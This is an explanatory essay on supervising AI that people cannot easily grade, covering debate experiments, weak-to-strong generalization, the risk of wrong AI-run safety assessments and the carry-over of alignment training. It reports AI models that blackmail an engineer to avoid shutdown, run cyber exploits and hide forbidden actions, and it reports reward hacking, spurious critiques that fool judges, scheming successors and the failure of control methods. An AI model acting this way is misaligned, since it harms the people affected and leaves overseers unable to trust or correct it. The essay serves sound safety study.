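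In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate works. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model that could see both the task and the answer judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers.

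In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that more rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so one independent critique was about as useful as the full debate.

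The rounds may matter more in training, which was the original purpose of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions approved, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. When the same model was also trained to criticize its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model rewarded for matching the correct answers.

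This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues describe, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

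### Earlier trials and the hidden story

In 2022, researchers had people debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long stories. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates and a bigger gap between what the judge and the debaters knew. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with both methods. Michael and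 colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to make a difference.

Two studies in 2024 replaced the human debaters with stronger language models. Khan and colleagues also hid the story from the judges, and found that debate helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. A study led by Kenton used AI judges and covered mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. It found that debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone when the debaters had no hidden text. Elasky and colleagues found that the benefit in the reading experiments shrank when the judge could see the story. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, and less of it from the judge evaluating arguments better.

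### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. In most of these trials, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this rule so that the judge couldn't infer the right answer from the side the consultant took, and described it as a worst case of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the same condition when it summarizes the evidence that debate beats consultancy.

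Rahman and colleagues' results show that debate's advantage over a single consultant depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If a consultant is right a share *a* of the time and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy is 0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*). This reaches debate's 70% when *a* is about 0.7. With a consultant who is right 90% of the time, it would be 79%, nine points better than debate. Judges would probably also trust a reliable consultant more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

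Debate could still be useful. When the consultant argued for a falsehood, judges accepted it 63% of the time, and those cases matter most to a developer worried about false approvals. But comparing average accuracy against a consultant who is wrong half the time gives little evidence about whether debate would improve on an ordinary assistant that is usually right.

A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues note that even this simple method was hard to beat reliably, both in their own experiments and in the 2024 study led by Kenton. Double consultancy, in which one adviser argues for each answer but neither replies to the other, is another fairer comparison. It was the strongest alternative to debate in a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues. It also resembles Recchia and colleagues' experiment with arguments for both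 answers. If double consultancy does nearly as well as debate, much of the benefit may come from hearing both sides and little from rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues' finding that extra rounds added nothing fits this explanation.

### Gaps in information and gaps in skill

In 2018, few AI systems were better than people at the tasks that mattered, so Irving and colleagues suggested experiments with debaters who know more than the judge, as a substitute for debaters who think better. Hiding a text from the judge creates this gap in knowledge, but it changes what a debater has to do to help the judge. A debater can close a gap in knowledge by quoting the right passage, whereas the judge of a metric geometry proof already has every line and can't tell whether the lines are right.

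Carro and colleagues hid no text from the judges, but their questions were about facts that a judge could have looked up, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, so Claude's advantage over the judges was probably still mostly knowledge. Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing skill, since the judge saw the whole problem. In one successful pairing, the debater alone could solve 61% of the logic puzzles and the judge alone only 29%. Kenton and colleagues' judge also saw the whole solution. But the judges in both studies were AI models, and the tasks had answers that a program could check.

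None of these trials shows whether a person without specialist training can judge research-level work after a debate. First Proof's graded solutions would make a direct test possible. Two models could debate whether a proof is sound for a non-specialist judge who has the full text, and researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the referees'. For comparison, other non-specialists could judge the same proofs after hearing from a single model that had chosen which side to argue. The transcripts would also show how often the honest debater argued that a proof was wrong but couldn't locate the error.

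## What can be done when no one can grade the output?

Researchers could test debate on First Proof's solutions because specialists have already graded them, but nobody can grade the claim that a future AI model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues focus on this claim because developers hope AI agents will do much of the research behind it.

### Handing safety research to AI agents

In the plan they examine, developers begin with an agent they are confident isn't scheming. Working with human researchers, the agent studies its more capable successor and helps produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developers put the successor to work too, partly on assessing the agent that will replace it. The process repeats with each new agent, and people do less of the research each time.

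The plan would fail if an agent sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to make the next agent safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue, in four steps, that an assessment could still be convincing but wrong.

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that nobody can check reliably.
2. AI-run research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, and these will probably be harder to spot than the errors in human research.
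3. Experience may not reveal a wrong assessment until the new agent has done serious harm.
4. Agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, and training them on human approval can't ensure that they do.

There is no safe, direct way to test whether a model would misuse real power. Even work that looks routine requires judgement. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, which situations to set up and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

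The third step matters because a wrong safety assessment may not leave time for later experiments to correct it, as they usually do in science. The error can also spread, since an unsafe agent would help assess its successor. If each of ten successive assessments had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong assessment would be about 18%.

Experience does correct some mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now helps investigate the causes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning.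 But this source of warning is weakening, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is, according to Lindsey, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble from AI research.

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.
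- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test might give itself away through details that no human reviewer would check.
- Agents' errors are more alike, because copies of a model share the same training and the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).
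- Agents can produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes connections between studies harder to trace.
- Methods for controlling a very advanced AI may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

The first reason has the most direct experimental support, although the experiments mainly used small models. The second could make errors either harder or easier to catch, since a strange mistake is sometimes obvious. The third fits the finding that 11 models all missed the same 72 errors in mathematics papers, but human reviewers share blind spots too. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once illustrates the fourth. The fifth is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Together they make it plausible that errors will be harder to find in AI-run safety research than in human research, but nobody has measured the difference.

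Agents might also invent the measures that researchers use to compare safety methods. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to score better on it.

### Ten studies and one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is false, they could all mislead in the same way.

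An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the studies, the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. A safe agent always gets a favourable result, and a scheming agent gets one a third of the time, so after one favourable result the odds that the agent is safe are 3 to 1. If the ten studies are independent, a scheming agent would pass all of them with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. Ten favourable results would then raise the odds that the agent is safe to 59,049 to 1, leaving about a 0.002% chance that it is scheming.

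Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent gets the same favourable results as a safe one. A scheming agent's overall chance of passing all ten is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10, barely more than 0.1. The ten results support safety by only ten to one, so the risk is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

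| Favourable studies | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind hardly help. If the assumption has a probability f of being false, the risk can't fall below f/(1 + f), however many studies there are. When f is 10%, that limit is about 9%. Testing the assumption would help more. If testing reduced f from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1%. Even one new study no stronger than the others would cut the risk from 9% to about 3% if it didn't depend on the assumption.

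This requires somebody to know that the studies share an assumption. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others come from the agents' shared training or from beliefs that all the reviewers hold. Comparing studies two at a time can miss links too. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are unrelated, yet knowing two of them is enough to work out the third. Links can also appear suddenly. For example, several papers might assume that an agent can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail once an agent learned how.

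Bowkis and colleagues mention several partial remedies. Engineers who assess other safety-critical systems have proposed diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which could help people account for the dependencies they know about. An agent could pick out a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Agents could instead run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. Reviewers would have less to read, but an assumption shared by all the original research could easily carry over into the new studies.

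Splitting the assessment into parts doesn't remove the problem either. Most existing methods, including the original form of debate, combine the parts as steps in a deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason.

### Training on related tasks that people can grade

If people can't grade the task that matters, they can train a model on a related task that they can grade and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. It is hard to tell whether such an experiment works. But there are already honesty tests with known results, so developers could train a model to predict those results. The model might then learn what makes models honest or dishonest, which would help it design the experiment.

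*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in 2023 by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known test of the hope that a model can go beyond what its supervisors can grade. To study whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

1. Train the small model on a task with known answers.
2. Have it label new examples, including some that it gets wrong.
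3. Train a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
4. Compare the result with the same large model trained on correct labels.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, (s − w) / (c − w), where w is the small model's accuracy, s is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and c is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 72% and 80%, the large model has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. A score of zero would mean that the large model did no better than the small model.

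The large models consistently outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. With an improved training method, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, it recovered much less of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own full ability. The successes probably occurred because the large model already had most of the skill and the labels only had to indicate which skill to use.

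People might be worse supervisors than the small model in one respect. Human errors may be easy to predict for a large model trained on huge amounts of human writing, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes instead of avoiding them. Burns and colleagues recognised this difference between their experiment and the problem it was meant to represent.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

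By 2026, developers were testing whether training in one setting changed a model's behaviour in another. The best-documented success is from Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

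| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| It also explains the values behind its choice | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least similar to the test. In them, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, whereas in the test the AI had to act, using software tools. Yet they worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas that resembled the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of bad behaviour.

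Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. A developer could therefore improve the test result without correcting the underlying fault, and the test would no longer reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this sort of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

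Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment in which a model, partway through its training, read documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model had read. Kutasov and colleagues had found that documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that such gains lasted through later training. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the effects of such documents don't reliably carry over. Lindsey says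 that, in Anthropic's own experience, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Small changes in the training examples also had large effects. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. They found what worked by trying many versions and measuring each one, which they could do because blackmail is easy to recognise. Developers couldn't improve a model's judgement about safety research this way unless they could tell good judgements from bad ones.

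### Why carry-over is hard to confirm

Suppose two models score equally well at predicting the results of honesty tests, but one has learned what makes a model honest and the other has learned the quirks of those particular tests. They will perform differently when they design a new experiment, but developers can tell which is better only if they can judge the designs. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on existing tests can't be more reliable than the tests themselves.

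Success on tasks that experts can grade gives some evidence about tasks they can't. If a skill had carried over in all 20 of the cases that experts were able to grade, and the next case were a random draw from the same group, developers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 14%. But the next case is not a random draw, because it was singled out as one that nobody can grade, and that difference may affect whether the skill carries over.

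Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement everywhere. They can point out that models already write well, although no program can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually tell. Models may therefore have learned to write well from human ratings of similar work, so their skill at writing doesn't show that they will do well where human ratings are unreliable.

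They see two ways to justify relying on carry-over. Researchers could develop a theory of how training generalises that is good enough to predict the result without a test. Without such a theory, they would need a better way to grade the target task, perhaps a form of scalable oversight. If that method were accurate but expensive, they could train on the easier task and use the method only to check whether the skill had carried over.

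The same gap appears in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's plan in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions when it has no opportunity to do serious harm. The good behaviour then has to extend to situations in which the AI could successfully turn against people, and developers can't safely create those situations to test it.

### Practice problems with known answers

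Researchers can still study the problem on tasks whose answers they know. One of the two kinds Bowkis and colleagues propose is the kind used in sandwiching, which only experts can grade. Researchers would train a model with feedback from non-experts, or on a related task that non-experts can grade, and then have experts check what it learned.

The other is finished research that the model has never seen. Researchers would take a project completed after the model's training data ends, give the model the early notes, code and meeting records, and ask it to continue. They could then compare its conclusions with what the human team found. Older models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training ended.

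These substitutes have their own weaknesses. A collection of finished projects will contain few of the questions that defeat human judgement, because people managed to finish every project in it. The published conclusion may also be wrong, and a model that noticed the mistake would then lose marks, as models did on faulty answer keys.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tests for particular weaknesses. To study how agents handle correlated evidence, researchers could ask them to forecast sets of related events and check whether the forecasts account for the connections. To study review, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. This would show which errors get past which kinds of review.

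### The case for optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that there is "a real shot" at doing so. His target is AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He reasons that if people can solve alignment themselves, they must be able to recognise good human research, and AI research of the same standard should not be much harder for them to evaluate.

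He notices a weakness in this argument. Researchers trust a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may lack that evidence about an AI. He therefore wants developers to examine the process as well as the output, by studying how a model's behaviour generalises and what happens inside it. This would take a great deal of research, much of which AI systems could help with.

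Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. For example, a claim about why models deceive people may predict the result of a new experiment. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, and companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to learn to evaluate its work in those fields too. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. People have a much weaker record of judging this kind of work, and experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

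One experiment supports the first half of that proposal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten kinds and worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer automated audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

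Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. This let them use a benchmark to determine whether each method worked, rather than rely on a fallible overall impression. The result is strong for problems benchmarks can measure, but it leaves open who will judge a benchmark, or decide what to infer about a more powerful model from ten good scores. In its summary of the work, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded, as opposed to measuring common failures.

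Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences has also drawn an objection from a reader on the forum LessWrong. The reader argues that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment always depends on human judgement and a failure may be final. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, the reader concludes, however hard people work on alignment. Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks economic incentives will help, but could do so too late if AI development speeds up sharply, so he also wants developers to be able to slow down.

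The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither objects to having agents run experiments whose results people can check, and both consider a safety assessment partly a matter of judgement. Carlsmith says that it requires people to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, which is the task Bowkis and colleagues think nobody can yet supervise. They differ over how much of this judgement AI systems would have to supply. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can supply most of it themselves until they have AI researchers as good as the best human ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect people's judgements to contain systematic errors even before then, and expect agents trained on those judgements to repeat the errors.

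A record of successful experiments won't settle this disagreement. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI may seem to go well at first and make people complacent. Another essay, *Returning to ARC*, says that even optimists about methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems that might turn against people usually expect these methods to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay predicts that different methods will fail at around the same time, so a developer who uses several may have less protection than it seems.
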